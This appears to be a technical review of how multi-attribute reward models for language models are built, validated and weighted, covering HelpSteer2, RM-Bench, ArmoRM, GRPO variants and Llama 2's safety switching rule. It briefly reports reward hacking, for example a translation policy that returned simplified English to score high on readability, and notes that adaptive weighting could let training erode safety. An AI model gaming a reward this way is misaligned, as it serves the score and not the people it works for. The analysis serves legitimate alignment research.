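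This comparison provides little evidence about whether each attribute score is accurate. The RewardBench result might be much the same whether all five heads were accurate or four were poor copies of the first. The comparison also doesn't test what happens when a user changes the weights, which is the main reason for having separate scores.

There is less evidence from policy training. Wang and colleagues used PPO to train one policy against their best preference-based reward model and another against an older five-attribute model. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests with GPT-4 as the judge, the starting model scored 55.7. Training against the preference-based model raised the score to 58.6, while training against the five-attribute model lowered it to 49.3 and made the answers shorter. But the two reward models were built on different versions of Llama, and only the first policy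 got a second round of training, so the attributes may not be the reason for the lower score.

### Whether a correctness score tracks correctness

An attribute score is valid if it responds to the quality it is named after and not to other features that tend to accompany it. Testing this requires answers that have one without the other. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) built a set of such answers from 1,327 prompts about chat, code, mathematics and safety. Most of the right and wrong answers came from GPT-4o, so a reward model couldn't succeed just by recognising the stronger writer. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled answers until one passed an automatic check and another failed. For chat, they got GPT-4o to insert factual errors, which people then verified.

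Each prompt's right and wrong answers come in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing them gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is "hard" if the wrong answer has the longer or more elaborate style, and "easy" if the right answer does. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, one reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" substituted. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

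NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which has the five HelpSteer2 heads, can be set beside Skywork's single-score model with 8 billion parameters. Guessing would score 50%.

| Accuracy (%) | NVIDIA, five heads | Skywork, single score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 71.2 | 69.5 |
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 60.6 |
| Code | 59.4 | 54.5 |
| Safety | 87.5 | 95.7 |
| Easy comparisons | 81.0 | 89.0 |
| Comparisons within one style | 71.4 | 74.7 |
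| Hard comparisons | 56.1 | 46.6 |

Style affected NVIDIA's model less than Skywork's. NVIDIA's accuracy fell by 25 points from the easy comparisons to the hard ones, while Skywork's fell by 42 and ended below chance. Separate verbosity ratings may have helped, but the models also differ in size and training data. Liu and colleagues don't explain clearly how they scored models with several outputs. They mention an "element-wise comparison of the reward vectors" but don't say which response wins when the elements disagree.

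Liu and colleagues then plotted the NVIDIA model's correctness score for each answer against its verbosity score. If the heads measured the attributes they are named for, right and wrong answers would separate along the correctness axis, and concise and detailed answers along the verbosity axis. The correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety domain, where one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies. In mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. The researchers conclude that the model does poorly at separating correctness from other factors.

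I think this conclusion goes a little too far, because the plot pools answers to different prompts. Suppose the correctness head gives right and wrong answers 2.4 and 2.2 on a hard problem, and 3.6 and 3.4 on an easy one. It has ranked both pairs correctly, yet the scores for right and wrong answers overlap. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the head ranks the right answer higher within each prompt, which would be the direct measure. However, the model's overall accuracy of about 60% in both domains suggests that the result would be poor.

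Overlap can occur because the head confuses correctness with style, or because the network can't detect the error in the proof or program. Better attribute ratings might fix the first problem, but the second requires a more capable model or a way to run the code. The correctness score can also legitimately change with length. HelpSteer's annotators rated completeness as part of correctness, so a detailed answer can deserve a higher score than a summary of it.

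Across four reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench had a correlation of 0.55 with how well the policies trained with them performed on mathematics, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for accuracy on RewardBench. With so few models, neither correlation is statistically significant.

### Looking inside ArmoRM and Skywork

We can also test whether attributes are separate by seeing which parts of the network produce them. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared ArmoRM with a later version of the Skywork model. Both have 32 layers, and each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block that add their outputs to the hidden state. Because a head is linear, its score splits exactly into the contributions of these 64 blocks plus a small remainder.

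Nadaf ranked the blocks by contribution on four groups of RewardBench pairs (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity) and compared the top ten for each group. Any two groups shared nine or ten of these blocks in Skywork (Jaccard similarity 0.82 to 1.00) and six to eight in ArmoRM (0.43 to 0.67). Skywork's preference formed late, reaching half its final size about 90% of the way through the network in every group. ArmoRM's preference reached that point between 64% and 78% of the way through on average, with much more variation between pairs.

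Nadaf takes this as a sign that ArmoRM uses different circuits for different qualities, but the evidence is suggestive at best, because a block can make a large contribution without mattering causally. Nadaf tested this by swapping a block's activity between the better and the worse answer and measuring the change in score. The effects were almost uncorrelated with the contributions in ArmoRM (an average rank correlation of −0.03) and negatively correlated with them in Skywork (−0.26), though these tests used only one pair per group.

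The bigger problem for judging validity is that Nadaf averaged ArmoRM's 19 heads into one direction and left out the gate, so the comparison doesn't show whether the correctness head responds to correctness. The average lines up with hardly anything. Its cosine similarity with the hidden-state direction that represents verbosity is −0.05, compared with 0.32 for Skywork's score, but its similarity with helpfulness is only 0.08, so it isn't picking out quality and ignoring length. The software can return all 19 directions separately, so testing each head directly would be fairly easy.

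### What newer reward models use instead

Most of the newer reward models in NVIDIA's reports are generative, meaning they write an assessment before giving a score or verdict. This didn't work well in 2024. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model trained to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while one trained only to choose scored 90.0. The later models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good judgements instead of having the model imitate annotators' explanations. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such models generalised better than Bradley-Terry ones, lowering the risk of reward hacking. NVIDIA trained its own on HelpSteer3, public votes between chatbot answers, and synthetic safety data.

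Developers still use named qualities, but now handle them outside the network's output layer. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) handles length with a separate adjustment to the reward and a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality, so it needs no verbosity head. Many developers also write rubrics, which list criteria for a particular task, and have a model grade answers against them. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning with rubrics or automatically checkable answers is now a standard stage of training. A rubric can include a criterion such as whether a travel plan covers five days, which no fixed set of five heads could express. The drawback is the extra computation. Nemotron-Cascade 2 compares every pair of answers to a prompt, so 16 answers would require 120 written judgements, while a model with heads would process each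 answer once.

Like attribute scores, a judge's written reasons may be invalid, even when its verdict is right. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compared two versions of a 30-billion-parameter judge, one trained only to give the right verdict and the other also trained to give consistent reasons. Policies trained with the second version did better on both parts of a chat benchmark, with a 7% gain in creative writing. Checking the reasons therefore seems worthwhile, at least for tasks with many implicit requirements.

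NVIDIA appears to have stopped training attribute heads for its main models. It has marked the hosted version of its 340B reward model as deprecated, and HelpSteer3 no longer includes the ratings that such heads need. In 2024, Wang and colleagues still recommended regression models for filtering training data. By June 2026, NVIDIA was using a generative model for some of this filtering too. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it used one to pick the best of several chat answers for the training set. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar training pipeline for the larger of its two models. NVIDIA may still use attribute heads for purposes that these reports don't mention.

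## The weighted sum and where its weights come from

A reward model with attribute heads produces several scores, and the most common way to combine them into one is the weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k r_k$, where $w_k$ is the weight on attribute score $r_k$. Choosing the weights is hard because the same weight can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much the attribute varies and which other attributes vary with it.

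### NVIDIA's published weights

NVIDIA recommends a set of weights for each of its two HelpSteer2 reward models, *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM* (70 billion parameters) and *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* (340 billion).

| Attribute | 70B model | 340B model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

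(The appendix to *HelpSteer2* misprints the 340B model's helpfulness weight as "0, 3". The model card has the right figure, 0.3.)

The weights determine how much of one attribute offsets a given amount of another. In the 70B model, one extra point of correctness offsets two extra points of verbosity. Each point of complexity adds 0.55 to the score, almost as much as a point of helpfulness, regardless of who is asking. An explanation written for a ten-year-old, with a complexity of 0, therefore gets 2.2 less from complexity than an expert's version with a complexity of 4. To make up the difference through helpfulness alone, it would have to be rated more than three points higher on that attribute.

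The question about the pop song, which asks for a "Yes or No", shows how the parts add up. Here are the ratings from the HelpSteer2 guidelines with the 70B model's weights:

| Attribute | Weight | "No": rating | "No": contribution | Full sentence: rating | Full sentence: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 4 | 2.60 | 3 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 4 | 3.20 | 4 | 3.20 |
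| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 1.80 | 4 | 1.80 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 0 | 0.00 | 2 | −0.80 |
| Total | | | 7.60 | | 6.70 |

The short answer wins by 0.90, mostly because of the verbosity penalty. The full sentence's complexity bonus of 0.55 offsets most of the short answer's 0.65 lead on helpfulness. If $w_v$ is the weight on verbosity, the gap is $0.65 - 0.55 - 2w_v = 0.10 - 2w_v$. When $w_v$ is above +0.05, the full sentence wins even though it is less helpful under the guidelines.

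The 340B model's weights give "No" 6.00 and the full sentence 5.51, so "No" scores higher again. But the full sentence's complexity bonus (0.47) is now larger than the helpfulness lead of "No" (0.30), so the full sentence would score higher without the verbosity penalty.

### Weights fitted to the benchmark

Wang and colleagues report in *HelpSteer2* that these weights came from "a search for optimal weights" for RewardBench, so the models' scores on that benchmark, 88.8 and 92.0, are partly fitted to the test. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on combining safety scores, criticises this practice because it risks leaking test data into the model.

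The inflation is probably small. Multiplying all five weights by the same positive number leaves every ranking unchanged, so the search had only four free numbers to tune against 2,985 pairs. The larger problem is that the weights are fitted to RewardBench and may not match what the model's users want. If RewardBench's better answers happen to be shorter than its worse ones, a search will give verbosity a negative weight even if users prefer longer answers.

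NVIDIA didn't train its policies on the five-attribute sum. For PPO, and for picking the best and worst of ten answers, Wang and colleagues used a "goodness score" with only the first three attributes of the 70B model:

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

They chose this score too because it separated RewardBench's better answers from its worse ones. It gives 7.60 to "No" and 6.95 to the full sentence. Although this score drops the verbosity penalty, the policy's answers didn't get longer during PPO. On the MT Bench test questions, they averaged 1,514 characters before PPO and 1,497 after it.

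### Nominal and effective weight

An attribute affects the ranking only if its scores vary between candidate answers. If every answer scores 4 for coherence, the coherence term adds the same amount to each total, and its weight has no effect on which answer wins. An attribute's effective weight, $w_k\sigma_k$, is therefore a better measure of its influence than the nominal weight $w_k$ in the formula. Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the attribute's scores, so the effective weight is how much the combined score changes when the attribute's score changes by one standard deviation.

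The standard deviations of the human ratings in HelpSteer2 give these effective weights:

| Attribute | Standard deviation | 70B effective weight | 340B effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.27 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Correctness | 1.27 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Complexity | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.76 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

In the 70B model, the nominal weight of coherence is more than half that of correctness, but its effective weight is less than a third that of correctness, because nearly all the answers were coherent.

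Effective weights change with the data even when the formula stays the same. Helpfulness ratings varied less in the original HelpSteer than in HelpSteer2, and verbosity ratings varied more. With the original ratings, the 70B model's effective weights would be 0.64 for helpfulness and −0.37 for verbosity, so the verbosity penalty would be 58% as large as the helpfulness weight, compared with 37% in HelpSteer2.

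The table is only a rough guide to what happens in use. It measures variation across all prompts, while best-of-n sampling compares answers to a single prompt. It also uses human ratings, which usually vary more than the scores from a head trained on them with squared error.

Effective weight also ignores the links between attributes. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive a formula that includes them. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of one reward after weighting, $\sigma$ is that of the total, and $X_i$ is the sum of the reward's covariances with all the others, then the reward's correlation with the total is

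$$\frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

When the rewards are uncorrelated, $X_i$ is zero and the formula reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. Ichihara and colleagues simulated two uncorrelated rewards with equal nominal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1, so the rewards' correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98. Optimising the total would therefore mainly optimise the second reward, despite the equal weights.

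### Why helpfulness and correctness are hard to weigh separately

The covariance term matters most for helpfulness and correctness, which have a correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2. Because these two attributes nearly always move together (collinearity), there is little evidence about how to split the weight between them.

In the 70B model, helpfulness and correctness have a total weight of 1.45. Moving $\delta$ of this weight from helpfulness to correctness changes an answer's score by $\delta \times (\text{correctness} - \text{helpfulness})$. The difference between the two attributes has a standard deviation of only 0.43, so moving all 0.65 of helpfulness's weight typically changes the score by about 0.28. This is small compared with the pair's contribution to the score, which has a standard deviation of 1.81.

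| Helpfulness weight | Correctness weight | Correlation with the published split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.00 | 1.45 | 0.99 |
| 1.45 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

These rows are very hard to distinguish with a benchmark search. If someone estimated the two weights by linear regression, the 0.943 correlation between the attributes would multiply the variance of each estimate by $1/(1-0.943^2)$, or about 9, making the margin of error about three times as wide as for uncorrelated attributes.

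This may be why NVIDIA's two models have different weights for helpfulness, 0.65 and 0.30. If we apply both sets of weights to the HelpSteer2 ratings, the parts of the two scores that come from helpfulness and correctness have a correlation above 0.99. The larger model's lower weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it rewards helpfulness less.

The split between correctness and helpfulness matters for unusual answers. If an answer is accurate but misses the point of the question, annotators might give it 4 for correctness and 1 for helpfulness. Those two ratings contribute 3.85 points under the published split, 5.80 if correctness gets all the weight, and 1.45 if helpfulness does. Such answers are too rare in HelpSteer2 to affect the correlations much, but a policy in training can learn to produce more of them if they receive high rewards.

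Collinearity also limits what users can get by changing the weights. Someone who sets the helpfulness weight to zero will still mostly get answers that score well on helpfulness, because answers that score well on correctness tend to score well on helpfulness too.

### Weights set by hand, set equal, or fitted to preferences

Many developers choose the weights themselves. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used a seven-part reward to train models to write code. The weights were 0.60 for passing every test, 0.30 for resembling a reference solution, 0.25 for running without errors, 0.20 for speed, and 0.05 each for correct formatting, valid syntax and successful compilation.

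Hand-set weights need no data and anyone can inspect them, but their effect is easy to misjudge. For example, a program must compile to run and must run to pass the tests. A program that passes therefore scores 0.60 higher than one that runs but fails, and 0.95 higher than one with a syntax error, not counting speed or resemblance.

Setting weights by hand often means trying several values. As a baseline for their method in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) trained policies on correctness, reasoning quality and conciseness, first with equal weights and then with correctness favoured by 5 to 1 and by 25 to 1. The 25 to 1 ratio worked best.

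Equal weights do not necessarily give attributes equal influence on the score, so they are not a neutral choice. They also did not consistently beat random weights when Li and colleagues compared the two on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. On RewardBench's safety tasks, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 scored 85.5 with equal weights and averaged 84.2 over three random draws. With an older Llama 3 model, equal weights scored 77.7 and random ones 80.6.

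A developer who has preference data can fit the weights to it. This is Bradley-Terry training with the attribute scores held fixed, so that only the weights can change:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\big[r_k(A) - r_k(B)\big]\Big)$$

For the two answers about the pop song, the differences in the five scores are 1, 0, 0, −1 and −2. If people prefer "No", fitting will raise the weight on helpfulness and lower the weights on complexity and verbosity. The pair provides no information about the weights on correctness or coherence, because the answers tie on both. Good estimates therefore need many pairs in which each answer scores higher than the other on at least one attribute.

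Fitted weights reflect the preferences of the people who made the choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a correlation of 0.90 between annotators' preferences and the difference in the two answers' helpfulness ratings. A fit to these preferences would probably give most of the weight to helpfulness, which is a rating of overall quality, and so would show little about how the annotators traded correctness against length. Leaving helpfulness out of the fit would show more about that tradeoff, although correctness would then take on much of the weight that helpfulness had.

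### Weights from the spread of the scores

Li and colleagues propose a method that needs no preference data to set the weights. They use entropy, which measures how evenly an attribute's scores are spread over the possible values. If a share $p(z)$ of the answers gets score $z$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$. It is zero when all answers get the same score and highest when every score is equally common. ENCORE gives more weight to attributes with low entropy:

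$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$, which Li and colleagues set to 2, controls how strongly entropy affects the weights. A very large $\tau$ gives equal weights, while a very small one gives nearly all the weight to the attribute with the lowest entropy.

Suppose one safety rule gives 90% of answers a 1 and the rest a 0, while another spreads its scores evenly over five values. Their entropies are 0.33 and 1.61. With $\tau = 2$, the first rule gets a weight of 0.66 and the second 0.34.

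The method is based on a finding that rules with higher entropy tended to be less accurate. Li and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on their ten rules, then checked how often each rule gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined. Li and colleagues suggest that when a rule's scores are evenly spread, they are close to random guesses.

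On RewardBench's safety tasks, ENCORE scored 88.5, compared with 85.5 for equal weights and 86.0 for a learned gate. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five test sets, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On the other four sets, the difference was 2 points or less.

The correlations are striking, but each comes from only ten rules, and there is no general reason for them to hold. A rule that gives every answer the same score has zero entropy, so it would get the largest weight even though it can't tell good answers from bad ones. A perfect rule, which gives 1 to every preferred answer and 0 to every rejected one, has an entropy of 0.69, so ENCORE would give it less weight than the lopsided rule in the example above.

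Li and colleagues also offer a theorem showing that an uninformative rule keeps a weight near zero when training fits the weights to preferences. But they define a "maximally entropic" rule as one that doesn't score correct answers higher than incorrect ones. This definition describes the rule's accuracy, which entropy doesn't measure.

The HelpSteer2 attributes would be a hard test for ENCORE. Coherence scores cluster near 4, so their entropy is probably low, and ENCORE would tend to give coherence more weight even though annotators agreed about it much less than about correctness.

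### Normalising rewards before adding them

Differences in spread become more important when a policy learns from the combined score. Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

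The usual way to combine several rewards is to add them and then normalise the total. A reward that varies more then has more influence on the result, as the formula from Ichihara and colleagues predicts. They trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and a more variable one for readability. Under GRPO, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model returned a simplified English sentence instead of a Japanese translation, and this scored 0.99 for readability. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

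Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them. This gives every reward the same standard deviation, so a weight of 1 has a similar effect for each, except for differences caused by correlations between the rewards. Readability rose only to 0.69, accuracy rose to 0.66, and the judge preferred the new translations 68.8% of the time.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) arrives at nearly the same method by a different argument, which is that normalising the total can erase differences between combinations of rewards. Suppose there are two groups, each with two answers scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. The answers' totals are 0 and 1 in the first group, and 0 and 2 in the second. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, although the better answer passes one check in the first group and two in the second. GDPO normalises each reward separately,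 so the advantages in the second group become −1.41 and 1.41. It then rescales all the advantages in the training batch together so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

Answers with the same total also become indistinguishable. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO gives the same advantage to any two reward combinations with the same weighted sum, if the rest of the group is unchanged. Normalising each reward separately generally gives them different advantages. The table below shows a group of four answers, where each answer gets one point for being correct and one for being short. The GDPO column omits the final rescaling.

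| Answer | Correct | Short | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right but long | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GRPO reinforces the correct answer and the short wrong ones equally. GDPO reinforces the correct answer more, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the rarer success count for more, and only one answer in the group is correct while two are short.

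Separate normalisation doesn't always favour correctness. If two answers had been right but long and only one wrong but short, the figures would swap, and the short wrong answer would get the highest advantage. The method thus replaces the developer's chosen trade-off with one that varies from prompt to prompt, depending on which quality is rarer. If equal weights did reflect what the developer wanted, the two kinds of answer would be equally good, and it would be correct to treat them the same, as GRPO does.

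Separate normalisation does not recover every lost distinction either. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that each total 1, because two pass only the first check and the other passes only the second. With equal weights, the normalised scores for the two checks are exact opposites, so they add up to zero for every answer and GDPO produces no training signal, contrary to what Liu and colleagues argue.

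GDPO usually did better than GRPO in experiments by Liu and colleagues. When they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, its average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It followed the required format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. A simpler fix is to keep GRPO's subtraction and drop the division. This preserves the difference between totals of 1 and 2, but models trained this way never learned the format.

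Later comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes and averaged each model's results across four tests. GDPO scored within 0.2 points of GRPO for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest.

Hu and colleagues' own method, CorrGRPO, keeps the weighted sum and changes only the divisor. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances and covariances of its parts, so a reward with a wide range can dominate GRPO's divisor. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the divisor. CorrGRPO uses correlations instead of covariances, which puts the rewards on the same scale.

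The divisor is the same for every answer in a group, so CorrGRPO keeps the developer's relative weights and changes only how strongly each prompt influences training. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.5% with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. Some of the gain could come from a change in overall update size. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes every advantage ten times as large under CorrGRPO but leaves the advantages unchanged under GRPO.

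### Weights that change during training

Another drawback of separate normalisation is that it amplifies noise once the policy has mastered an attribute. Nearly every answer then gets the same score on that attribute. The small remaining differences are mostly noise, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation enlarges them. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers in which fluctuations of ±0.05 on a mastered reward become ±1.41. Real differences on the other reward become ±1.73, so the noise is almost as large as the signal and reverses the order of two answers.

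SAW reduces the weight of rewards the model has already mastered. At each step, it sets each reward's weight in proportion to its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. In tool-calling tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding SAW raised accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% for GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% for GDPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO alone scored 35.6%, below GRPO's 36.3%, and adding SAW raised GDPO's score to 36.6%.

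These gains are small, and the rule is risky. If 99% of answers are safe, the safety reward hardly varies, so SAW gives it little weight. Training could then trade some safety for higher rewards on other attributes until unsafe answers became common enough to raise the weight again. Developers can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities of their own, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

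In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two other ways to adjust rewards during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

One method keeps the weights that people chose and changes the size of the whole reward. After each step, Lu and colleagues test the policy and measure how much its results add to the hypervolume, the region of outcomes that the best policies so far match or exceed. If the increase is $\Delta HV$, they multiply the next rewards by

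$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV)$$

This factor is 0.5 when the policy has made no progress and approaches 2 when it has made a lot. The factor leaves the ratios between the attributes unchanged.

With the REINFORCE algorithm and weights that favoured accuracy, all three measures improved, and accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.5%. With equal weights, accuracy and clarity got worse. The factor should have almost no effect under standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels anything that multiplies all the rewards equally. So the small differences that Lu and colleagues report for GRPO may be due to chance, unless they used a different version of the algorithm.

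The other method changes the weights themselves, using the gradient of each objective. A gradient is the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to improve that objective fastest. Lu and colleagues compute an influence score for each objective by taking the dot product of its gradient with the sum of all the gradients:

$$I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle, \qquad w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}$$

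Here $\eta$ and $\mu$ control how fast the weights change. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points the same way as the others.

For example, a toy policy with two parameters might have gradients of (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 0) for clarity and (0, 1) for conciseness. They add up to (3, 1), so the influence scores are 6, 3 and 1. If all the weights start at 0.33 and $\eta/\mu$ is 0.1, they become 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26 after one step.

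In the real training runs, the weight on conciseness similarly fell quickly to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy, which took longer to learn. With GRPO, the gradient method matched the best fixed weights on accuracy, at 83.6%. Its answers averaged 650 tokens, compared with 831 or more for the fixed weights, and its clarity score was higher. With another algorithm, RLOO, the gradient method again gave shorter and clearer answers, but its accuracy was a point lower than with the best fixed weights.

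The gradient method is useful to a developer who wants every attribute to improve and doesn't mind which mixture results. It works poorly for a user with firm priorities, because those priorities affect at most the starting weights. An attribute that conflicts with the others tends to lose weight, though it is often the one the user most needs to protect. Lu and colleagues also found limited gains with Llama 3.1 and Ministral models of about the same size, for which shorter answers were consistently less accurate.

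### How far the weights control the policy

Even fixed weights may not have the effect a developer intends. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Both weights started at 1, and they lowered the length weight to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 in turn. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, though a lower weight should have allowed more of them. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

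The fixed-weight runs by Lu and colleagues show the same thing. To compare with the gradient method, they trained two policies with GRPO. The first used weights of 0.5 for accuracy and 0.25 each for conciseness and clarity, and the second used 0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 each for the other two. The second policy wrote slightly longer answers despite its higher conciseness weight, averaging 842 tokens instead of 831, and the two were almost equally accurate. In earlier runs with a different learning-rate schedule, the higher conciseness weight shortened answers, but only from 701 tokens to 650.

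Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences in difficulty. Their policy learned to keep its answers short within about 100 steps, long before it had made much progress on correctness. A policy still gains from earning an easy reward at half the weight, unless doing so lowers the other attribute's score too much. Once every answer earns a pass-or-fail reward, changing that reward's weight has no effect.

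Giving the length reward only to correct answers made the effect of its weight more predictable. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 then steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as intended. With GDPO and a weight of 1, restricting the reward this way raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

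## Weights that change with the prompt

A fixed weight has to suit every prompt, and sometimes no fixed weight can. Suppose one user sets a maths exercise about how much of a uranium sample remains after a century, and another asks how to build a bomb. A reward model scores two answers to each prompt for helpfulness and safety, from 0 to 1:

| Prompt | Answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
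| Maths exercise | Correct, with full working | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Maths exercise | Short and wrong | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Bomb request | Instructions | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Bomb request | Refusal | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Both maths answers are harmless, but the correct one mentions uranium more often, which lowers its safety score. If the two weights add up to 1, the correct answer wins only when the safety weight is below 0.4, and the refusal of the bomb request wins only when it is above 0.5. Safety weights of 0.1 for the maths exercise and 0.8 for the bomb request would get both right.

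A more accurate safety score would also solve this problem, because two harmless answers would get the same safety score and its weight wouldn't matter. So prompt-dependent weights are partly a way to ignore a score on prompts where it is mostly noise. The case for them is stronger for style. Even with a perfectly accurate verbosity score, no single fixed weight would suit both a yes-or-no question and a request for a travel guide.

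### Llama 2's switching rule

For its 2023 chat models, Meta used a rule that switches between two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained the two separately because the goals sometimes conflict, which may make it hard for a single model to score both well. On pairs where annotators strongly preferred one answer, the safety model gave that answer the higher score 94.3% of the time on Meta's safety test but only 64.6% of the time on its helpfulness test. The helpfulness model did so 89.9% of the time on the safety test and 80.7% on the helpfulness test.

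If $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the combined score is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta tagged prompts that might draw an unsafe answer. For these prompts, the weight on safety is 1 and the weight on helpfulness is 0, whatever the answer. The cut-off of 0.15 is meant to catch unsafe answers to untagged prompts, so the weights for those prompts depend on the answer. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers below the cut-off were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers fell below it. If the same rate held on untagged prompts, nearly half of the unsafe answers to them would be rewarded only for helpfulness.

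Switching can also produce odd rankings. On a tagged prompt, a useful safe answer and a curt refusal get the same reward if their safety scores match. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer whose reward is its safety score of 0.14 ranks above a safe but useless answer whose reward is its helpfulness score of 0.05.

Using the cut-off also assumes that 0.15 means the same thing on every prompt, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee. Meta compared its scores with annotators' ratings on a seven-point scale and found them well calibrated overall, though they could be miscalibrated for particular kinds of prompt.

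### How ArmoRM sets its weights

ArmoRM, short for Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model, replaces this all-or-nothing choice with a different mix of weights for each prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe how they built it in two stages. (They are a different team from Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA.)

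The first stage fits 19 attribute heads, which they call objectives, to ratings from eight datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
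| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Whether the answer is safe |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Overall score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | Score from a judge model |
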